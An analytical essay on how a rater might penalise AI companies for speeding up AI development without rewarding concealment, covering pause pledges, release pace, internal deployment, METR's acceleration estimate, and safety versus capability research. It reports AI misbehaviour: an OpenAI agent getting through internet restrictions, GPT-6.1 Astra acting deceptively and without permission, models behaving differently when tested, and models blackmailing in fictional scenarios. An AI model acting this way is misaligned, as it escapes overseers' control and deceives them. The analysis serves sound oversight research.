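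It is safer to score a company's current text and keep a public log of changes than to deduct extra points for breaking a promise. If the rater took off another 4 points, the company that retreated would end up at −1, below those that never promised anything, and cautious lawyers would recommend promising nothing. Karnofsky (2024) makes a related argument in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He regards companies' early commitments as first drafts that they should release quickly and improve, and he would rather have critics track how often companies revise them than attack their lack of rigor. He wrote this before the retreats of 2026, and a log would need to distinguish revisions that improve a commitment from those that let the company escape it.

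Outsiders can easily miss that a company has dropped a commitment. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its ASL-4 safety level by the time its models reached the level below, ASL-3. When Anthropic released its first ASL-3 model in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had dropped this promise and that the main version history on its website didn't flag the change. A marked-up document linked from the same page did discuss it. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, though not the detailed warning signs it had promised.

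Published pause conditions bind a company only as long as it wants them to. The company also sacrifices the least for the credit they earn while the trigger is still far away. If Anthropic had received 8 points a year for its pledge from 2023, it would have collected them for two years while the pledge required almost nothing, then withdrawn the pledge as the sacrifice drew closer.

Securities filings don't commit a company to any particular pace, but in the United States investors can sue if a company misstates or leaves out something important when it sells shares. That makes both lying and silence riskier, which may explain why Anthropic has been more direct with investors than with the public. After reading the full registration document, Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic will pace the frontier only if the whole industry does. He also writes that its core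 business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

Some of a filing is less informative, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. An expert on public offerings told CBS News that sprawling risk sections are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Coverage is also uneven. Privately held companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral publish nothing comparable, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, spent about 38 pages of its prospectus on the risks of its whole business, including rockets.

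The most useful disclosure came in an amended version of Anthropic's filing. *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* (UA.News) reports that the company told investors its future models may soon cross its own threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", though none has yet. The company added that it hadn't always noticed such acceleration immediately. Deducting points for this would punish Anthropic for one of the most informative things any developer has said about its own speed, and would encourage other companies to describe the same facts more vaguely. A rater would do better to treat the disclosure as a reason to examine Anthropic's actual speed more closely.

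## Scoring release pace and the incentive to conceal

The easiest sign of a company's actual speed to observe is its release pace, meaning how often it makes new models available outside the company and how much more capable they are. Release dates are public, and outsiders can test the models. A rater could measure releases per year, the points a company's best public model gains on capability tests per year, or the days between the end of a model's training and its release. But a company can improve its result on any of these measures without developing AI more slowly.

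### Counting releases, points and days

The number of releases is the easiest measure to manipulate. OpenAI set five records on the ECI between February 5 and April 23, 2026 (three if versions released on the same day count once), which together raised the frontier by 5.7 points. If OpenAI had held back its other models and released only its strongest, GPT-5.5 Pro, on April 23, its count would have dropped from five to one, but the frontier would still have reached 161.29 that day.

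Bundling has some real effect, because customers would have got the earlier gains up to 11 weeks later. But OpenAI's own researchers could have used the models all along, and the public would have faced a single jump of 5.7 points instead of three smaller ones. Counting releases also penalizes small, cheap models that do little to advance the frontier. Google's Hydrogen, which Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists among November's new releases, would count as much as a flagship.

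Measuring points per year removes the reward for bundling, since one large release counts as much as five small ones with the same total gain. A company could still improve its score for one year by delaying a release until the next. If OpenAI's rating year had ended on April 22, GPT-5.5 Pro's 3.38 points would have fallen into the next one. They would then count against OpenAI a year later, unless it held back another model at the end of that year too. Averaging scores over several years would remove most of the benefit of delaying.

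The result also depends on which capability index is used. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability. On three, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, which Epoch built from a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. A company rated badly under one index could cite another.

The number of days from training to release is harder to interpret, because a long gap can be good or bad. In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people build biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that he postponed the release for almost a week of tests, and the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared. That delay made the release safer, but a company can also use a model privately during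 a long gap. Anthropic finished training one model in July 2026 and still hadn't released it on November 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

Sometimes the company doesn't choose the gap. Mowshowitz's *AI #167* reports that the White House blocked an expansion of access to Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026. His *AI #173* describes how the government kept Claude Fable 5 offline for at least a week in June because there was a way around its safeguards. A rater who counted these delays as restraint would credit Anthropic for the government's decisions.

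Even the length of the gap can be unclear. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* reports Amodei saying in early 2025 that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released one version in June 2024 and an upgrade in October, so the gap was anywhere from two to nine months, depending on which version he meant. Developers also train models in several stages, and a company could make the gap look shorter by running a brief final stage just before release.

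### What happens before release

A more serious problem is that a model can speed up AI development through internal deployment, before any customer sees it. Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model, including to build the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company gives Claude loosely specified engineering problems and lets it find the method. Claude also runs well-specified experiments at least as well as skilled people, though it is still much worse at choosing which goals to pursue.

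In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI systems, drew attention to internal deployment. Outside researchers know least about models that a company uses only internally, and Apollo acknowledged throughout the paper that it had little information about current practice. In a January 2025 post, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR had already argued that testing models before release is not an adequate way to manage their risks.

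*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains why so little of this becomes public. When a released model causes problems, the public notices and the company often fixes them. Internal use doesn't get this scrutiny, and most legal duties begin only when a company releases a model. Yet a company's internal use of its models helps determine what it can release later.

The best evidence of how much a rater could miss comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that this estimate is very uncertain and that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth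 in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but with a lot of uncertainty.

METR estimated the acceleration at 1.9 times on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 shortly before, and METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says he thinks these unreleased models defeat the argument that the pace hasn't changed apart from a single jump with Mythos. Someone who looked only at public models could still make that argument.

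METR's figure may be too high, since the index covers tasks that are easy to check and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But even if Anthropic has sped up by much less than METR thinks, a penalty on release pace would give it a reason to hide the speedup. Suppose a company's internal models used to improve by 15 points a year and now improve by 30, while its public releases still improve by 15. After a year, its score for release pace hasn't changed, but its private models are 15 points further ahead of its public ones, three-quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

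Outsiders usually have to take a company's word for how large this gap is. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI had no complete internal system significantly more advanced than its public models. That may well have been true then. A year later, Anthropic had three unreleased models from the previous six months.

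### What stopped in 2026 and what went on

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in some respects in 2026. The table separates what each company stopped from related work that continued.

| Company | What stopped | What went on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | One kind of training for models meant for release, for two weeks, and the largest planned training run | The release of GPT-6 Astra in September |
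| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | The release of GPT-6.1 Sol |
| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Plans to train its base model further |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Use of existing models |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each new advanced model to build its successors, for 14 days | Use of older models for the same work |

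OpenAI's two-week pause in August covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company used the time to harden its research environments and expand its monitoring. The September pause came after an AI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Both pauses interrupted development, so they probably slowed OpenAI more than a late release would have.

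OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. But OpenAI hoped to turn the base model, the product of the first and broadest stage of training, into later GPT-6 models. By November 19 it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. A rater who counts releases would record one fewer for OpenAI, even though the company kept most of what it had built.

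Anthropic's delay affects an earlier stage, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. He confirmed that the delay would last "at least six weeks" in a post that Common Dreams reproduces. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, he said that no incident had prompted the delay, that Anthropic had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and that it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones.

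A six-week delay slows development little compared with the acceleration METR measured. If Anthropic now moves twice as fast as before, and it stopped all development for six weeks, it would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92, so it would still be 77 percent faster than before. The actual delay probably slowed Anthropic less than this, because it affected only the pretraining of one model.

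The 14-day wait could matter more later, if AI shortens development cycles. Suppose a company finishes a new model every six weeks and needs that model's help to start on the next one. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle from 42 days to 56, so the company would complete a quarter fewer cycles per year. If AI shortened the cycle to two weeks, the same wait would halve the number of cycles per year. The actual effect would be smaller, because older models can do some of the work during the wait.

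Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would cut the number of six-week cycles by about 60 to 70 percent in the same example. He says that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time, and that even a short wait stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks that even the longer waiting periods are too short. Yoon says that nothing in Amodei's proposals would prevent a dramatic acceleration from today's pace.

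### Small steps and provoked rivals

Fewer releases can also do harm, because people then have to adjust to larger jumps, as they would after a long halt in training. People also learn what a model can do by using it. OpenAI's Greg Brockman makes a related argument from the developer's side, telling Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company needs to see the technology in the real world and get feedback to develop it further. OpenAI sells these models, so it would presumably want to release them anyway.

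The opposing argument is that every release provokes rivals. Google's release of Gemini 3 Pro led to a code red at OpenAI within two weeks, and a public model also gives competitors something to study and copy. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic respond in kind by releasing no new Opus or Mythos model until about the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded Astra or Sol or another company caught up. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol that same week, as he noted in *AI #188*, so the first exception already applied.

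There is no reliable estimate of the size of either effect. The code reds had no clear effect on OpenAI's pace. Small steps help only if people have time to adjust between them, and Mowshowitz thinks releases now come too fast for that. A rater therefore has no good basis for treating a release as harmful in itself. If the company has already built the model and uses it every day, releasing it may be safer than keeping it private. The strongest reason to take points off is that the company built the model so quickly.

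### Understating what a model can do

A company could hide progress by holding back a model, or by releasing it and making it look weaker than it is. Developers currently have the opposite incentive, since good benchmark results attract customers, and critics worry about inflated scores. If the rating deducted points for high scores, a company could stop publishing its best results, test the model without tools, or limit its reasoning time.

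In the earlier example of Epoch's formula, the last unit of capability raised a model's score only from 88 to 95 percent, so a developer could hide that whole unit by letting the model fail seven more questions out of a hundred. Hiding capability this way is easiest on tests where the model is already close to a perfect score.

A company could also release a deliberately weaker version and keep the stronger one. It might have a good reason. Anthropic's safety policy, as Infobae described it in 2025, allowed the company to weaken a model on purpose if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place immediately. A rater couldn't tell from the public model's scores whether the company had weakened it for safety or to improve its rating.

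Outside testing limits how much a company can understate the abilities of a released model. A company can't easily tell customers that its model is the best available while persuading Epoch that it is mediocre, and independent testers can choose their own settings. For internal models, the company controls both access and testing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also expects models to become more aware of when someone is testing them. A model might then behave differently in a test, so a rater could get a misleading score even from an honest company.

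### Scoring internal capability

The obvious reply is to score what the company has built, released or not. Pachocki offered one possible measure, perplexity, when OpenAI published internal data on its base models going back to GPT-3.5. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means the prediction is, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

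OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model at about 0.76 began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes that developers agree on a limit that none will cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

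A rater could use perplexity without waiting for a release, and it would be harder to improve with selective benchmark results. But perplexity misses much of what makes current models capable. Pachocki concedes that the long reasoning some models do before they answer doesn't lower it at all. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's best ECI score rose by almost 29 points over the same period. If a rater penalized only low perplexity, companies could put more effort into reasoning and other later stages of training.

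Comparisons between companies are also difficult because each uses its own data and its own way of dividing text into tokens. Microsoft made a direct comparison by running its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, with OpenAI's permission. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But the test data comes from OpenAI's private code, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

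Internal benchmark scores of the kind METR examined would also capture reasoning. With these scores, it makes more sense for a rater to compare points gained per year on a common scale, including models each company has not released, than to score only acceleration. Scoring only acceleration would favor a company that has always moved fast over a slower one that has recently sped up. For example, if one company gains 20 points every year and another goes from 5 points a year to 10, the second has doubled its pace but is still half as fast as the first.

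### Making silence more costly than speed

A company with fast internal progress would have a strong reason to refuse such a test. Anthropic let METR investigate and got headlines about its models improving twice as fast while its chief executive called for a slowdown. METR's report covers only Anthropic, so if a rater deducted points for the report's findings and none from companies without a comparable investigation, other developers would learn to refuse METR access.

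To avoid encouraging concealment, the rater could penalize non-disclosure more heavily than any disclosed speed. Suppose three companies would lose 2, 6 and 10 points if they disclosed how fast their internal models were improving. If the penalty for non-disclosure were only 5 points, the two faster companies would stay silent. If it were 12, all three would do better to disclose, and the fastest would still lose the most points.

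This works only if the information is true, and companies' own assessments can be unreliable even when the companies don't intend to deceive. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and question framing. A rater would need an outsider to check the figures and would have to penalize a false figure more than a missing one.

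Disclosure could also speed up the field. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version of its November report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep secrets, but it is also plausible, because a technique that doubles one company's pace could do the same for its rivals.

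The rater, though, only needs to know how fast the models are improving, which a company can disclose without revealing its technique. OpenAI published its perplexity scores while acknowledging that they would show competitors where it stood. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that companies normally treat such figures as trade secrets. Calvin argues that the figures can't be very sensitive if OpenAI published them.

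A rater should also be more patient with a company that has a legal reason to stay silent. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic was in a quiet period until December 14 after its stock market debut, and that publishing new figures could expose it to lawsuits over why they weren't in its prospectus. A rater could give such a company a later deadline and apply the full penalty if it missed that one.

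### Giving credit for delays

If disclosure reveals speed, companies will want credit for slowing down, which gives them an incentive to invent delays. For example, a company that can't start training before January could announce a November target and then postpone it by six weeks, citing safety, without giving up anything.

Real delays can be just as hard to judge. Anthropic had planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024, but Amodei later said only that it would arrive "at some point", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. Other leading companies were reportedly struggling with disappointing results at the time. Perhaps Anthropic was being careful, but the model may not have been good enough to sell. A rater who gave credit for every missed date would reward companies whose models fell short as much as companies that chose to hold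 back.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. To apply this, a rater would credit a delay only after an outsider had seen the original schedule, confirmed that the company could have kept to it, and checked how it used its chips and researchers in the meantime. If the company used half the computing power intended for the delayed model to train another one, a 42-day delay might earn credit for 21 days.

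The outsider should also record why the company stopped. OpenAI's September pause was probably right, but it followed a failure of its own security. If such a pause earned points, a company that let an agent escape and then stopped for two weeks would score better than one whose agents never escaped. To avoid this, the rater could credit only delays that go beyond fixing the company's own mistakes.

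Amodei says Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay was of this kind, and he has described it in unusual detail. But METR's investigation ended on October 29, before the delay began, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that his call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Until an outsider compares the November schedule with what Anthropic did, a rater should list the delay as a claim and award no points for it.

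## Research that advances both safety and capability

A rater who penalizes a company for making AI more capable has to decide which of the company's research counts toward the penalty. This is difficult because some methods developed to make AI safer have also made it more useful and profitable.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After pretraining, a language model only continues text, so it may follow a question with another question instead of an answer. To change this, a developer shows people two of the model's replies to the same request and asks which they prefer. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these preferences, and adjusts the language model until its replies get high scores from the reward model.

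Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, saw it as a first step in alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people want. People can often recognize good behavior even when it is hard to write down a formula for it. Christiano expected basic RLHF to run into trouble once people could no longer judge what a system was doing. He wanted to move on to methods in which AI helps people judge, but he thought researchers needed to get the basic version working first.

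RLHF also helped make chatbots good enough to sell. It trained them to follow instructions and gave companies a way to reduce offensive replies, which had been a problem for earlier chatbots. OpenAI used it for ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after launch.

Christiano defended his work in 2023, arguing that others would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially, and that training on examples of good replies worked nearly as well. He also thought that holding back useful methods would only lead to a larger jump later. He guessed that all his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

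One critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of that, a month or more, to RLHF. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought it forward by one to four weeks and thought a version without RLHF would have done about as well.

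There is little evidence to settle this. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023, as an example of what happens without RLHF. But it was only a guess that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF, and another participant thought the company had simply trained the model badly.

If Christiano is right that others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work did little harm but also little good. He replied that it helps to do things sooner. That is fair, but the benefit depends on how much safety researchers gained from the extra years. Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up methods hadn't worked well on models as weak as GPT-3, so safety researchers could perhaps have waited.

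Some critics doubt that RLHF is safety research, because it rewards replies that look good to people and so may hide a model's problems without fixing them. Christiano answered that researchers can still study models trained without it, but he also denied that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment. So even its leading defender wouldn't want a rater to exempt all RLHF work from the penalty.

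### Safety scores that rise with capability

Many safety tests are unsuitable for separating safety research from capability research by which tests each improves, as *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) showed. The paper applied principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks to find the single score that best captured the differences between the models. This general capability score explained about 71 percent of the variation. The paper then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on this score.

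A correlation of 100 percent means that the safety benchmark and the capability score rank the models identically. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40 percent as low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing what is morally acceptable | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
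| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to bypass safeguards | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

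About half the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. A company could raise its scores on these by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Their example is Google DeepMind, which reported results on part of the bias benchmark BBQ as a safety measure. That part correlated 77 percent with capability, and BBQ's creators had included it only for comparison.

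Even two measures of the same property can differ widely in how closely they track accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 90 percent of the time when it says it is 90 percent sure. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 96 percent correlation with accuracy, while another, RMS calibration error, had only a 20 percent correlation. Suppose one model is always 90 percent sure and right 90 percent of the time, and another is always 60 percent sure and right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so both have an RMS calibration error of zero. But the Brier score, where lower is better, also depends on accuracy, so it is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second.

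These correlations can help a rater reject bad safety tests, but they can't show whether a research project is capability work. Smarter models tend to do better on TruthfulQA, but a researcher might still improve a model's score without making the model smarter.

The 2024 figures also come from models that are now far behind the frontier, but newer evidence still supports a general capability score. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75 percent of the variation in ten capability benchmarks across 156 models. Safety is harder to reduce to one number. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that eight safety benchmarks measured three different abilities across 134 models. One was strictness in refusing requests, which was almost unrelated to the ability that TruthfulQA measured. Models that refused more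 harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

Newer studies give mixed evidence on whether more capable models are safer. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that computer-operating agents that followed instructions better were generally safer, though it left out runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task. But *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models take dangerous actions, found capability and safety "largely decoupled". Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models tested and among the worst behaved, while Claude 4 Sonnet was also highly capable but behaved much better than most. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how 15 models handle human rights in everyday situations, GPT-6.1 Sol was clearly the most capable, but its score for avoiding harm was barely above that of the much weaker Kimi K2.6.

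*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such results depend on the choice of models and measures. Across 21 models, those with more knowledge were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and avoiding these behaviors). With 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16. The paper also examines R-Judge, a benchmark that tests whether models can spot unsafe behavior in records of what AI agents did. By one measure, its correlation with general knowledge was 0.85 for the first nine models and 0.16 for 20. A model that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models tested on R-Judge's main score.

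A rater who relied on a single correlation could therefore reach the opposite conclusion after adding a dozen models. It would be safer to use several safety tests, publish how each one correlates with capability, and recalculate the figures every year.

### Models that do safety research

A stronger model can also do safety research itself. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) asked whether models that now help build their successors could speed up alignment research to the same degree. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026) then tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks.

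For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and used the result to choose its next attempt. The agents improved all ten behaviors, and the improvements carried over to tests the agents hadn't seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while methods from human researchers closed 20 percent.

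This comparison favors the agents, because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, so a company could run many more agents for the same money.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The early version had already received some alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's alignment score to 65 percent, close to the 72 percent of the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training.

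These results give a leading developer a reasonable argument against a penalty for capability. If Opus 4.8 can find fixes for deception, building it contributed to safety. But developers could use the same argument to excuse almost any capable model. Agents that can improve a model's honesty scores by trying one training method after another could probably improve its mathematics scores in the same way. Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Their results cover only problems that existing tests can measure.

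To credit Anthropic for the safety research that Opus 4.8 made possible, a rater would need to know how much worse an older model does at the same research with the same time and budget. If the older model does almost as well, the extra capability contributed little.

### Two ways to misclassify research

A rater can make two opposite mistakes with research that advances both safety and capability. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, of whom 60 work on capability, 15 on safety research that doesn't advance capability, and 25 on methods like RLHF that advance both. The company loses a point for each researcher the rater counts as working on capability.

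If the rater counts the mixed group, the company loses 85 points. It would lose the same number if it moved all 25 people in that group to ordinary product work, so the rating gives it no reason to keep them on research that also helps safety. Moving them to pure safety research would reduce the loss by 25 points, but that may be a mistake if their current work does more for safety.

If the rater exempts everything the company calls safety research, the company loses only 60 points. It could then reduce the loss to 40 points by relabeling the projects of 20 capability researchers as safety research, without changing anyone's work.

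Relabeling capability work as safety research wouldn't require much dishonesty. Ren and colleagues point out that people tend to treat whatever a safety team publishes as safety research, and that researchers have a reason to describe their work as safety research when they apply for grants. A penalty on capability work would give companies another reason to relabel it.

### Measuring the side effects

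*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) suggests judging research by its results instead of its label. It asks researchers to report how much a method improves safety and how much it improves general capability, and calls the second effect a capabilities externality. In its view, safety research should make models safer than ordinary progress would.

Suppose each point of general capability normally brings one point on a safety test. Method A adds 10 points of safety and no capability. Method B adds 12 points of safety and 8 of capability. Ordinary progress would have brought 8 of B's 12 safety points anyway, so B contributes 4 points, compared with A's 10.

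A rater shouldn't literally calculate the "safety-capabilities ratio" that Hendrycks and Mazeika also speak of loosely, because a method with a higher ratio can add less safety beyond ordinary progress. A method that added 1 point of safety and 0.1 of capability would have a ratio of 10 but add only 0.9 points of safety beyond ordinary progress. One that added 20 points of safety and 4 of capability would have a ratio of only 5 but add 16.

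To apply this, a rater would have to test the safety and capability of the same model with and without the method. For a leading developer, that means access to unreleased models. The rater would also need to know how much ordinary progress improves safety, and the results from Wang and colleagues suggest that this estimate could vary a lot depending on which models are included.

Small side effects are also hard to detect. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. With 200 to 300 questions per test, they could rule out only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but every method still passed. Detecting a change of 2 points would have required roughly 30 to 40 times as many questions. Their check also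 ignored gains in capability, which this kind of rater would care about most.

RLHF shows that the side effect a rater finds can also depend on how and when they measure it. Hendrycks and Mazeika use preference training as an example of safety work with predictable capability side effects, since people prefer smarter models. But Christiano thought RLHF mainly made models more useful, without adding much to the capabilities that make them dangerous. A rater who used exam questions might find a small side effect, while one who asked customers might find a large one. When Christiano's team first tried RLHF on a language model in mid-2017, the results didn't look promising enough to pursue at a larger scale. A rater who tested the method then would have had no hint of its later role in ChatGPT.

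Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the objection that researchers need more capable models to study some safety problems. They reply that safety researchers already have plenty of neglected problems to work on and can wait for others to build stronger models. This is a good answer for a university group, but it is less convincing for Anthropic, which would have to rely on its competitors to build those models.

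### Scoring publications or whole companies

A rater could instead take points off only when a company publishes a method that helps others build stronger models. Publication is easy to observe, and AI Lab Watch already wants companies to keep some capabilities research to themselves. But publishing a method like RLHF also helps other companies make their models safer. If the rater penalized OpenAI for publishing it, OpenAI could avoid the penalty by keeping the method secret and using it to get ahead. To judge such choices fairly, a rater would need a confidential list of what each company had decided not to publish, and experts who could assess which safety benefits others lost as a result.

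The simplest solution is to stop classifying research and use internal test scores to measure how fast all of a company's models improve, whatever the reason. A company couldn't lower its penalty by renaming a project, and most safety research would add little to the penalty. Christiano argues that safety researchers usually account for a small part of total progress, because there are few of them and they aren't trying to speed it up. If a company's models improve by 15 points a year and 0.3 of those points come from safety research, that research accounts for 2 percent of the penalty.

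Scoring whole companies would still miss how RLHF helped OpenAI's competitors and drew investment to the field. A rater who tried to include these effects would again have to settle whether ChatGPT sped up AI by one week or sixteen weeks.

A company could still get credit for safety research in its practice score, as it does in AI Lab Watch. The measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika propose would be most useful there. To get the credit, a company would have to show an outsider test results with and without its method, and the rater would subtract whatever ordinary progress would have achieved. A company that kept its research private would get no credit but wouldn't lose any points.

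## How a penalty on leaders can reward laggards

A rater could rank companies by subtracting each one's capability contribution from its practice score. This may be reasonable when all the companies are at the frontier. But in the Future of Life Institute's index of nine companies, the six with the lowest safety grades are also the six that have never set a capability record, so they would lose no points.

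### A combined score

Here is one possible formula, as an illustration:

combined score = practice score − penalty weight × share of the frontier's gains

The practice score is a company's overall score in the summer 2026 index, where an A is worth 4.0. Each company's share of the gains comes from the ECI records between GPT-4 and April 2026. OpenAI's share is 77 percent, Google's 14 and Anthropic's 9. The penalty weight is the number of grade points a company would lose if it had made all the gains alone. At a weight of 1, OpenAI loses 0.77 points, slightly more than the difference between a B and a C+.

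| Company | No penalty | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.57 | 2.48 | 2.39 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 1.51 | 0.74 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.87 | 1.73 | 1.59 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI and DeepSeek also keep the same score at every weight.

OpenAI falls below Google DeepMind at a penalty weight of about 0.43, below Meta at about 1.25, and below last-placed Mistral at about 2.5. Mistral, which has no published safety framework and got an F, would overtake OpenAI without changing anything. Anthropic falls below Meta only at a weight of about 14.9, so a weight that puts OpenAI last barely affects Anthropic.

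These thresholds depend on the start date. If the rater counts only gains since GPT-5, OpenAI falls below Mistral at a weight of about 2.9, and Google DeepMind falls below Meta at about 2.7 instead of 4.9.

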